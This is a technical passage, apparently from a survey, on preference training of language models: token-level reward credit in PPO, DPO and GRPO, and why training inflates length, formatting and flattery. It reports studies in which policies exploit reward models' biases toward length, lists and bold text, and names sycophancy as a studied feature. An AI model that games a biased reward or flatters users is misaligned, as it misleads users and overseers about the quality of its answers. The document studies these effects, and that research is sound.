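Chan and colleagues propose using the reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens of a response. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, these weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to a given calculation. The method takes the weights from the reward model's last layer at the point where it produces the score, averages them over the layer's attention heads, and rescales them to add up to one over the response. Each token's share of the score is its rescaled weight. They compared this with leaving the score at the end of the response and with dividing it equally among the tokens, keeping the total the same in every case. The table gives the average reward during training.

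| Task and policy | Score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 (2019) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J 6B (2021) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B (2023) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

The results for film reviews are the best evidence that attention identifies useful tokens, since equal shares did worse than no redistribution. For summaries, the confidence intervals overlap. For dialogue, equal shares account for 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained, so most of the benefit came from spreading the score rather than from weighting it by attention. A judge model preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the ordinary one in 69% of comparisons, but Chan and colleagues don't report the same test for equal shares. In another experiment with film reviews of up to 160 tokens, ordinary training became unstable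 as the reviews got longer, while training with either kind of redistribution remained stable.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the score. If a response has one good part and one bad part, the method rewards both or penalizes both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They also prove that their redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged. Their proof treats the redistribution as potential-based shaping, with a potential that depends on the final score. While the policy is still sampling, the text so far doesn't determine that score. The conclusion follows more simply because each response keeps its total reward.

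Even so, the redistribution can distort PPO's updates. At λ = 1, a token's advantage includes only the rewards from its own position onward. If the four tokens of "On the Moon." each receive 0.25, the first token's advantage includes the whole score, that of "Moon" includes half and that of the full stop includes a quarter. When the score is split equally across a 100-token response, the last token's advantage includes only 1% of it, even if that token determines whether the answer is right. Attention shares have a similar problem, since an early token's share depends on later text. On average, these methods therefore reduce the weight of late tokens, much as temporal-decay DPO does.

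Scoring the response as it grows avoids the problem. *RED* (2024) gives each token the change in the reward model's score when that token is added:

rₜ = R(x, y₁ … yₜ) − R(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. They depend only on the text so far and can be negative, so a wrong year could lower the score at the incorrect digit. However, developers usually train reward models on complete responses, so the score of half a sentence may mean little.

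Later methods divide the reward in more complex ways. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes SCAR, which splits the final score among pieces of the response according to their Shapley values. A piece's Shapley value is its average contribution over different combinations with the other pieces. *S2T-RLHF* first assigns a reward to each sentence and then splits that reward among the sentence's tokens. The shares are positive, so an incorrect token still gets a reward with the same sign as the rest of its sentence. The network that sets the shares is trained alongside the policy, while the reward model stays fixed.

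A developer can also train a model to supply token rewards. *ARCA* describes *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) as learning a Q-function from ordinary preferences, without labels on individual tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) instead extracts token rewards from an existing process reward model, which judges the correctness of reasoning steps. It reports gains on mathematics and programming over PRIME, which updates a reward model during training, and SPRO, which uses the policy's own log-ratios. All three methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison favors rewards based on judgments of correctness, but these require a process reward model that is reliable for the task, which is harder to obtain for open-ended chat.

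### DPO token rewards inside PPO

Zhong and colleagues combine the two main approaches in reinforced token optimization (RTO). They first train a DPO model on preference pairs. They then run PPO, in which each token's reward includes its log-ratio under the DPO model, multiplied by a constant β₁:

rₜ = β₁ log[ π_DPO(yₜ | …) / π_ref(yₜ | …) ] − β₂ log[ π(yₜ | …) / π_ref(yₜ | …) ].

The last token also receives a score from a small reward model, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses. The DPO model stays fixed, and PPO applies the DPO model's token rewards to text the current policy generates.

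All methods in the next table started from the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B (2024) and used UltraFeedback as the preference data. The scores are win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Where the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No reward | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | No separate reward | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | No separate reward | 25.46 | 14.5 |
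| PPO | Last token | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO, delayed | Last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RTO, by sentence | End of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO | Every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| RTO, shaping only | Every token, with the total equal to the reward model's score | 27.52 | 19.2 |

The clearest controlled comparison is between the three versions of RTO that differ only in where the reward arrives. Spreading the same total reward across all tokens, instead of giving it at the last token, raised the scores by 5.9 and 7.2 points. The shaping-only version subtracts the DPO rewards again at the last token, so they change the timing of the reward but not its total. It performed about as well as full RTO, which supports Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the timing matters more than the additional reward.

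This shaping would not help if the critic were exact, because adding a potential changes the future reward and the value by the same amount, leaving their difference, the advantage, unchanged. The gain suggests that PPO's critic had not learned the values well enough and that the DPO log-ratios supplied some of the missing information. VinePPO's improvement from better value estimates is consistent with this. RTO matched PPO's performance on AlpacaEval 2 with about an eighth of the data.

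Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to find the best response. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a search that uses only whole-response scores may need Aᴴ samples. With token rewards, A^min(ξ+1, H) samples are enough if the best response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ) under an ideal policy. For A = 2, H = 3 and ξ = 1, this reduces the number of samples from 8 to 4. The proof assumes that the token rewards are the ideal policy's log-probabilities. A DPO model provides only an approximation of these, so the theorem doesn't predict how large the benefit will be in practice.

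### How the updates compare with DPO

Within a response, GRPO is closer to DPO than to PPO. In both methods, the gradient coefficient from Wang and colleagues' survey starts out equal for all tokens of a response. With a group of two, the connection is even closer. Whatever the two scores are, as long as they differ, their normalized advantages are +1 and −1. Without length normalization, the first GRPO step then follows

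∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x),

which is DPO's direction for the same two responses. DPO's pair weight shrinks as the margin grows, while GRPO's advantages remain ±1 for as long as the reward model finds a difference. GRPO also samples new responses as training proceeds.

Fresh sampling changes which tokens receive credit. A token with probability p appears in only a fraction p of the samples, so its average push is

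p(A_v − Ā),

where A_v is its advantage and Ā is the average advantage over all possible next tokens. If Ā is zero, a bad token with probability 0.001 receives a five-hundredth of the push on an equally bad token with probability 0.5. In standard DPO, a rejected token with probability 0.001 receives about twice the push of one with probability 0.5. Reinforcement learning therefore concentrates on mistakes that the model still makes, while DPO can spend much of its update on text the model would almost never write. The disadvantage is that a good token the policy rarely samples gets little credit too, whereas DPO can push it up whenever it appears in a chosen response.

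Mu and colleagues computed GRPO's advantages as usual, then trained on only the correct or only the incorrect responses. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 2025 scored 82.7% on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition before this training. It scored 84.9% after training on both kinds of response, 85.1% with only incorrect ones and 80.0% with only correct ones. Lowering the probability of the model's own recent mistakes was therefore enough for a small gain. This is consistent with the harm from rejected responses in DPO, where the rejected text may already be very improbable.

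In the RTO experiment, PPO beat DPO by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.0 on Arena-Hard. Unlike DPO, PPO trained on new samples and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a critic, any of which could explain its lead. SimPO, which has none of these, beat PPO by 6.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 1.7 on Arena-Hard. Running PPO and GRPO with the same reward model, prompts and length normalization would better isolate the effect of the critic's token-level credit.

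## Why response length changes

Language models often write longer answers after preference training. This has three possible causes. Judges may prefer longer answers. The chosen responses in the training data may be longer than the rejected ones. The DPO loss also adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so a longer response contributes more terms. Longer answers can be better if they contain more of what the user needs.

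### Length in judgments and training data

Language models that act as judges tend to favor longer answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with GPT-4 as the judge, in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 rewards length for its own sake, since better models may also give more detailed answers.

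Chosen and rejected responses in preference data usually differ little in length. Park and colleagues report that in Anthropic's human preference dataset of Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, so the chosen responses are 5% longer. For the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the imbalance by always guessing that the longer response was the chosen one. This guess was right for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of human-labeled long answers to general questions. It was right for 59.6% of pairs from the Stack Exchange technical forums, where upvotes determined the label, and for 63.1% in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues.

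They then trained reward models on each dataset and used them to train versions of Llama 7B (2023) with PPO. To separate length from other improvements, they sorted responses into groups of similar length, 20 tokens wide, and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length,

R = 1 − | n/L − 1 |,

where n is the length of the response and L is a target length. The win rates in the table are against the SFT model, with a panel of simulated annotators as the judge.

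| Dataset | Tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. The share was smaller on Stack Exchange, where the SFT model's answers were already close to the maximum length. On all three datasets, the learned reward models did only about as well as a reward based on length alone.

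Length alone did not determine which answers the judges preferred. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the SFT model for WebGPT and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. A model rewarded only for length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens, so training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding and leads the model to write more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but it hardly changed on Stack Exchange.

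The reward models learned a stronger preference for length than the data might suggest. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. Most training pairs had little effect on these models, and their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data so that the chosen response was shorter as often as it was longer. The correlation disappeared for WebGPT and Stack Exchange but stayed at 0.62 for RLCD. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, to barely above chance (52.6%) on WebGPT. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of only 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model. So for these technical questions, training could make answers both shorter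 and better.

### What the sum over tokens does

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward depends on response length because it sums log-ratios over tokens. Suppose that after some training, a 300-token chosen response has an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token, and a 100-token rejected response has an average of 0.01. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 300 × 0.02 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The table compares this pair with two variations.

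| Case | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 300 tokens at +0.02, rejected 100 at +0.01 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.038 |
| Same lengths, signs reversed | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.062 |
| Chosen 100 tokens at +0.02, rejected 300 at +0.01 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.052 |

With the signs reversed, the longer response loses as much as it gained before. The sum therefore doesn't inherently favor long responses. It multiplies the average change per token by the number of tokens, whether that change is up or down. In the last case, the chosen response is ahead by 0.01 per token, as in the first, but the rejected response has the higher reward because it has three times as many tokens.

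In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes DPO verbose. They say DPO overestimates the reward of a long chosen response, and that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient. But a larger margin lowers the pair weight, which is 0.038 in the first case and 0.052 in the last. The longer response contributes more because it has more tokens to push. These pushes favor the long response in the first case and go against it in the last.

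To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They used DPO to train Tulu 2 13B (2023) on each subset. The model's average on five benchmarks rose from 49.7 to 51.0 with the longer chosen responses but fell to 40.6 with the shorter ones. Its score for following precise instructions also fell with the shorter ones, from 37.2 to 6.0. Pairs from the same dataset can therefore improve a model or seriously harm it depending on which response is longer, although the two subsets may also differ in other ways.

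### Do summed log-probabilities favor short answers?

People often say that summed log-probabilities favor short responses. A token's log-probability is never positive, so adding a token never raises the sum. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 100-token response has a log-probability of −50, and a 300-token response has −150.

This argument doesn't apply to DPO, because DPO compares log-ratios between the policy and the reference model. These ratios all start at zero, so both responses begin with the same implicit reward, whatever their lengths. The reference model therefore partly normalizes for length. *SimPO* (2024) reports that average log-probability depends less on response length after DPO than after training with a loss that has neither a reference model nor length normalization.

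Training with a loss that has no reference model pushes the model toward longer answers, even though long responses start with lower scores. Suppose we apply the logistic loss to β times the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, with β = 0.1, and the longer response's log-probability is lower by 100. If the chosen response is the longer one, the margin is −10 and the pair weight is almost 0.1. If it is the shorter one, the margin is +10 and the pair weight is 0.0000045. The loss is already close to zero when the shorter response is chosen, so nearly all of the gradient comes from pairs in which the longer response was chosen.

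The version of SLiC-HF in Liu and colleagues' survey has this problem because it compares summed log-probabilities directly. RRHF and preference ranking optimization (PRO), which learns from rankings of several responses, avoid it by dividing each response's log-probability by its length.

### The end-of-response token

A response ends when the model generates an end-of-response token, so its length depends on the probability of that token at each position. In DPO, the end token has the same factor as every other token in its response.

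The other tokens also affect it, because raising the logit of one token lowers the rest. Suppose the end token has a probability h at every position and one logit that all positions share. In a chosen response of n⁺ tokens, the last position pushes this logit up by w(1 − h), where w is the pair weight, and each of the others pushes it down by wh. The total is w(1 − n⁺h). A rejected response of n⁻ tokens contributes −w(1 − n⁻h), so the net push is

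wh(n⁻ − n⁺).

With h = 0.01, if the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the net push is −2w, and the model becomes less likely to stop. Swapping the lengths gives +2w. At the start of training all pairs have the same weight, so these pushes cancel over a dataset in which chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. In this simplified model, the sum over tokens turns a difference in length between chosen and rejected responses into a push on the end token, but it doesn't make responses longer by itself.

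Real models rarely stop mid-sentence, so the choice between stopping and continuing arises mainly at the ends of sentences. Suppose the chosen answer is "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. It carried three astronauts." and the rejected answer stops after the first sentence. The answers first differ where the chosen one has " It" and the rejected one has the end token. The update raises the logit of " It" relative to that of the end token, with the full pair weight. Even if the judge preferred the longer answer because of the added fact, the update directly trains the model to continue after the first sentence.

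### Why DPO can double the length

Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B (2023) on HH and TL;DR and sampled 256 answers from each model. After DPO, the answers were about twice as long on average, and many were far longer than typical answers in the preference data. Smaller β led to longer answers.

A difference of 5–8% in the data could be enough to explain this. DPO optimizes toward the policy that reweights the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, rather than imitating the length of the chosen responses. This reweighting can turn a slight preference into a large change.

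Suppose the reference model ends its response with probability 0.01 after each token, so its average length is 100 tokens, and each additional token adds 0.0005 to the reward. A judge with this reward would choose an answer 100 tokens longer only 51.2% of the time. With β = 0.1, each additional token multiplies a response's weight by exp(0.005), and the best policy has an average length of about 198 tokens. With β = 0.5, the average is only 111. This agrees with the effect of β that Park and colleagues observed, although real length distributions are more complicated and a judge's preference for length will eventually level off.

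Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on responses that the trained policy generated. They conclude that the reward is biased toward length outside its training distribution, as explicit reward models often are.

Some of this correlation would appear even without a preference for length. When the policy itself generates a response, the expected log-ratio at each position is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is never negative. If the divergence averages 0.05 per token and β is 0.1, a 100-token response has an expected implicit reward of 0.5, and a 200-token response has 1.0. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards once the policy differs from the reference model, whatever it has learned.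 The regression doesn't show how much of the correlation this effect explains.

Length also grew in the beam search experiment by Rafailov and colleagues. Beyond five beams, the summaries became much longer and their win rate fell, even though the judge tends to prefer longer text. The researchers interpret this as over-optimization of the implicit reward. The result would also depend on whether the search divides log-probabilities by length, because an additional token can only lower an unnormalized sum.

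### Changing the loss to control length

R-DPO, the method that Park and colleagues propose, adds a penalty of α per token to the goal from which DPO is derived. The same steps then lead to the loss

L = −log σ( m + α(n⁺ − n⁻) ),

where m is the usual DPO margin. The new term is constant for each pair, so it affects only the pair weight, which becomes βσ(−m − α(n⁺ − n⁻)). With α = 0.01, one of the values they used for HH, a pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.012. If the chosen response is 200 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.088. All tokens in a pair still share the same factor, so a necessary explanation in a long answer loses as much weight as padding.

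R-DPO kept answer lengths close to those of the SFT model without a significant change in win rate. Models trained with R-DPO and a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models with β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher on HH and 15% on TL;DR.

The penalty also changed how training progressed. On HH, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already nearly twice as long as the SFT model's. With R-DPO, the win rate kept improving for two epochs and ended higher, with answers just over half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler differences in quality.

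SimPO removes the reference model and uses average log-probabilities. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes its loss as

L = −log σ( (β/n⁺) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ ),

where γ is a target for the difference between the two rewards. As Wang and colleagues show, the two responses share one scalar, and each divides it by its own length. With 300 chosen and 100 rejected tokens, each rejected token therefore has three times the factor of a chosen one.

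SimPO's reward is based on a response's average log-probability per token, which can rank responses differently from the total log-probability of generating them. A 300-token response with an average of −0.4 ranks above a 100-token response with an average of −0.5, although its total is −120 compared with −50, so the model is far less likely to generate it. This weakens the argument for SimPO that its reward matches the likelihood that matters when the model generates text.

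Lu and colleagues keep the reference model in their method, SamPO. At each update, they randomly select as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains, and add up only those tokens' log-ratios. In the first example from the table of margins, the implicit rewards would be about 0.2 and 0.1, and the margin would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. Swapping the lengths would leave the margin at 0.1. Each token of the 300-token response has a one-in-three chance of contributing to a given update, so the update will often miss the token that decided the judge's preference.

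They also tried dividing by length and multiplying by the average length of the two responses. This scored 14.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with Tulu 2 13B, compared with 17.6% for SamPO. They prefer sampling because averaging removes the variation between tokens. But in the example, averaging also gives every token twice the factor it has on average under SamPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

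LD-DPO, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, reduces the weight of the tokens by which the longer response exceeds the shorter one. If n is the length of the shorter response, the modified log-probability is

Σ_{t ≤ n} log π(yₜ | …) + α Σ_{t > n} log π(yₜ | …),

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the ordinary log-probability, and at α = 0 the loss ignores the additional tokens.

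The LD-DPO paper attributes DPO's verbosity to larger derivatives for long, improbable responses, but this asymmetry exists only for derivatives with respect to raw probabilities and doesn't explain why the model learns to write longer answers. LD-DPO's discount can still help by reducing the extra tokens' effect on training. But the discount depends only on a token's position, so if the correct result comes at the end of a long solution, LD-DPO reduces the credit for the result along with any padding before it.

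The next table applies the simplified end-token model to all five losses at the start of training. The discount also applies to the reference model. The table uses α = 0.01 for R-DPO and α = 0.5 for LD-DPO. For SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1, and the two responses have equal average log-probabilities.

| Method | Factor on chosen tokens (300) | Factor on rejected tokens (100) | Push on end token | Push with lengths swapped |
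|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | −0.050 | −0.100 | +0.100 |
| R-DPO | 0.012 | −0.012 | −0.024 | +0.176 |
| SimPO | 0.005 | −0.015 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
| SamPO (average) | 0.017 | −0.050 | −0.033 | +0.033 |
| LD-DPO | 0.050, then 0.025 | −0.050 | −0.075 | +0.075 |

The optimizer largely cancels differences in overall scale, so signs and symmetry matter more than sizes. Only R-DPO pushes harder toward stopping when the chosen response is short than toward continuing when it is long. The other three corrections reduce the influence of length differences without changing their direction, so they can't fully offset a dataset in which most chosen responses are longer.

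Because SimPO and SamPO give the two responses different factors, a shared opening also gets a net push, which is downward in this example.

The simplified model doesn't account for all of LD-DPO's effects. It predicts that discounting only the extra tokens of longer rejected responses would make outputs longer, because those tokens push the language model toward stopping. With Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024), however, this discount shortened the average AlpacaEval 2 answer from 393 tokens to 351. Discounting only the chosen responses gave an average of 352, and discounting both gave 308. This may be because either discount weakens the overall update, which would leave responses closer to their original length.

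### Comparing methods at equal length

If a judge prefers longer answers, a method can raise its win rate by making the model write more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this in the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the benchmark fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction after removing the effect of length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

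Correcting win rates for response length can change which method looks better. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with Tulu 2 13B, a version of DPO that periodically updates the reference model had a raw win rate of 12.2%, compared with 11.8% for SamPO, but its answers averaged 400 tokens to SamPO's 339. After the correction, SamPO led by 17.6% to 14.2%.

The table below gives average answer lengths in tokens and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The first two comparisons are from Lu and colleagues. The last is an average over the six models in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, which are two versions each of Llama 2 13B (2023), Llama 3 8B (2024) and Qwen2 7B (2024). All the preference training used UltraFeedback.

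| Method | Tulu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 tokens, 10.0% | 421 tokens, 22.9% | 285 tokens, 19.7% |
| DPO | 372 tokens, 15.0% | 422 tokens, 23.2% | 337 tokens, 21.8% |
| R-DPO | 250 tokens, 13.4% | 377 tokens, 27.4% | 278 tokens, 22.5% |
| SimPO | 336 tokens, 7.8% | 375 tokens, 31.3% | 316 tokens, 21.7% |
| SamPO | 339 tokens, 17.6% | 375 tokens, 32.0% | 316 tokens, 23.0% |
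| LD-DPO | – | – | 270 tokens, 25.4% |

DPO made answers longer for Tulu 2 and for all six models in the last column, but not for Llama 3 8B Instruct in Lu and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that the length of its answers was already stable because its developers had trained it extensively, including with DPO. But Llama 3 8B Instruct is also one of the six models in the last column, where DPO lengthened its answers from 326 tokens to 393. Even before this additional training, the model's answer lengths and win rates were very different in the two papers, so their scores can't be compared directly.

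The ranking of methods is also uncertain. Each paper's method came first in its own comparison. For LD-DPO, the researchers tried ten values of α and found that the best value varied between models, but they report only one setting each for SimPO and R-DPO. The R-DPO setting, α = 0.05, may have been a poor one. At that value, a pair whose chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of only 0.000005, so it has almost no effect on training.

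SimPO's results vary the most. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it beat DPO by 8.1 points in Lu and colleagues' experiment and trailed it by 1.1 in the other paper. The LD-DPO paper suggests that SimPO is less stable because it has no reference model. The models in these comparisons all date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have continued to use length normalization with a reference model, for instance in the OLMo family's variant of DPO.

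Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH and TL;DR and found that length control can also be too strong. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of the SFT model, without a correction for length.

| Method | HH: tokens | HH: win rate | TL;DR: tokens | TL;DR: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 250 | 74.5% | 54 | 61.0% |
| DPO with SFT on chosen responses | 41 | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% |
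| R-DPO | 246 | 69.0% | 47 | 58.1% |
| SimPO | 15 | 78.9% | 32 | 33.3% |
| SamPO | 113 | 82.8% | 70 | 65.7% |

R-DPO hardly shortened the HH answers here, unlike in Park and colleagues' experiments with the same model and dataset. SamPO more than halved the length of the HH answers but produced longer summaries than DPO on TL;DR. SimPO's HH answers averaged only 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred response in the dataset offered to provide links, while SimPO's entire answer was "Sure!" GPT-4 still chose SimPO's answers over the SFT model's in 79% of comparisons, so a judge that generally favors longer answers can also reward answers that are too short.

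Human judges give SamPO some independent support. Lu and colleagues trained a model based on Qwen1.5-72B (2024) on about 480,000 preference pairs, and a team of 30 annotators marked its answers as acceptable or incorrect. On average across reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play, the annotators marked 78.2% of answers as acceptable after SamPO, compared with 72.0% after DPO and 70.0% before preference training. The gain over DPO was largest in logical reasoning, at 10.3 points.

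## How style, formatting and favorite words spread

Preference training can make responses longer. It can also lead models to use more lists and bold text, flatter the user, or repeat certain words. One reason is that style recurs across preference pairs, while most facts don't. The year of the Moon landing may affect the choice in a single pair, but thousands of pairs can contain a list marker or the opening "Great question!" Each pair changes the probability of such a token only slightly, but the changes add up if the token is more common in chosen responses, regardless of why the judges chose them.

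### How small updates add up

Suppose that 60% of the chosen responses in a dataset begin with a list marker, compared with 40% of the rejected ones. To keep the count simple, treat the start of every response as the same context, in which the model gives the marker a probability of p. A chosen response with the marker pushes the marker's logit up by w(1 − p), where w is the pair weight, and a chosen response without it pushes the logit down by wp. Rejected responses do the reverse. The average pushes are:

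- Chosen responses: w[0.6(1 − p) − 0.4p] = w(0.6 − p)
- Rejected responses: −w[0.4(1 − p) − 0.6p] = −w(0.4 − p)

The pushes on the marker add up to 0.2w per pair, regardless of p. With a starting weight w of 0.05, they total 10 over 1,000 pairs. A date that decides one pair gets a push of 0.05, so the marker's total push is 200 times as large.

Training keeps increasing the model's use of the marker even after it matches the rate in the chosen responses. If the marker occurs independently in the two responses, it appears only in the chosen one in 36% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 16%. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the DPO loss is lowest when a response with the marker has a margin of log(0.36/0.16), or about 0.81, over one without it. With β = 0.1, the log-odds of the marker have to rise by 8.1 to produce that margin. A model that started out using the marker half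 the time would then use it 99.97% of the time, compared with 84% for β = 0.5.

This count ignores differences between contexts. A list marker in an answer about cooking has a different gradient from one in an answer about law, and their pushes add up only to the extent that the gradients point the same way. Gradients for style tokens probably overlap more than those for facts, because style tokens tend to follow similar text, such as a line break. The count also ignores the rest of each response. If the model learns to tell the two responses apart by their content, the pair weight falls and the marker receives less push. Finally, the count doesn't distinguish a marker that judges like from one that merely appears in better answers, and neither does DPO at the start of training.

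Real differences are often much smaller than the gap between 60% and 40%. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) reports that in LMSYS-Arena, a dataset of users' votes on chatbot answers, 18.5% of the preferred responses and 15.8% of the others contain exclamation marks. Under the same simple assumptions, with β = 0.1, even this difference would multiply the odds of an exclamation mark by seven, raising the share of responses that contain one from 17% to 59%. The direction of the difference depends on the dataset. In UltraFeedback, 22.5% of the preferred responses contain exclamation marks, compared with 24.0% of the others.

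### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges respond to formatting itself by removing a given format from responses and asking models to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs for each format. The table shows how often each model preferred the formatted version, with ties counting as half. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
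|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias, trained further from FsfairX | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr, a DPO model | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo favored every format. OffsetBias was trained on data meant to remove other biases, but its preference for lists was stronger than FsfairX's.

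Zephyr's preferences were calculated from its implicit reward. Zhang and colleagues consider them consistent with its training data, UltraFeedback. Its preference for links is, but it also favored exclamation marks, which are less common in UltraFeedback's preferred responses. Its low figures for other formats don't necessarily show that it learned to disfavor them. The formatted version often has extra tokens, and if training has made those tokens less probable, as often happens with DPO, each one lowers the summed reward.

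A very small number of preference pairs can give a reward model a strong preference for a format. Zhang and colleagues removed responses with the target format from a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs. They then added pairs in which the two responses differed only in whether they used that format, and the formatted one was always chosen.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
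|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition is at most about 100 pairs. So few are enough because they all show the same preference and nothing in the remaining data contradicts it. The balance of preferences among pairs that differ in a feature therefore matters more than the feature's share of the dataset.

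A reward model trained on data that still contained formatted responses preferred bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. Deleting every pair with a formatted response reduced these figures to 49.0% and 52.5%, so the preference data must have caused most of the bias. But the deletion also removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Adding a loss term that penalized the correlation between the reward and the number of formatting marks reduced the figures to 50.5% and 53.0% with little loss of accuracy.

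The policy also learns the bias. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) write five answers to each prompt, used their reward models to select the best and the worst, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Afterward, the model used bold text and lists more often, even when the pairs came from the baseline reward model, whose scores barely depended on list markers. Lists may have accompanied other features that this reward model scored highly, such as more complete answers. If so, DPO would have credited the markers as well.

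In a second experiment, on a Llama 3 8B model whose only post-training was SFT, PPO and an iterative version of DPO both increased formatting more than ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with new responses each round. After the first round, the model used about as much formatting as one trained with ordinary DPO on all 60,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods that keep sampling new responses exploit a biased reward more efficiently. But these methods also had more freedom to move away from the original model. Iterative DPO updated its reference model after each round, and PPO started with a KL penalty of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Comparing models at the same distance from the original would show how much the new samples contribute.

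### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

Formatting is easy to remove from a response, but tone and word choice are harder to isolate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The language model then rewrote each new version to remove the feature. Because both versions had been rewritten, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel when the two are compared. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. The models tested were four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three commercial models acting as judges.

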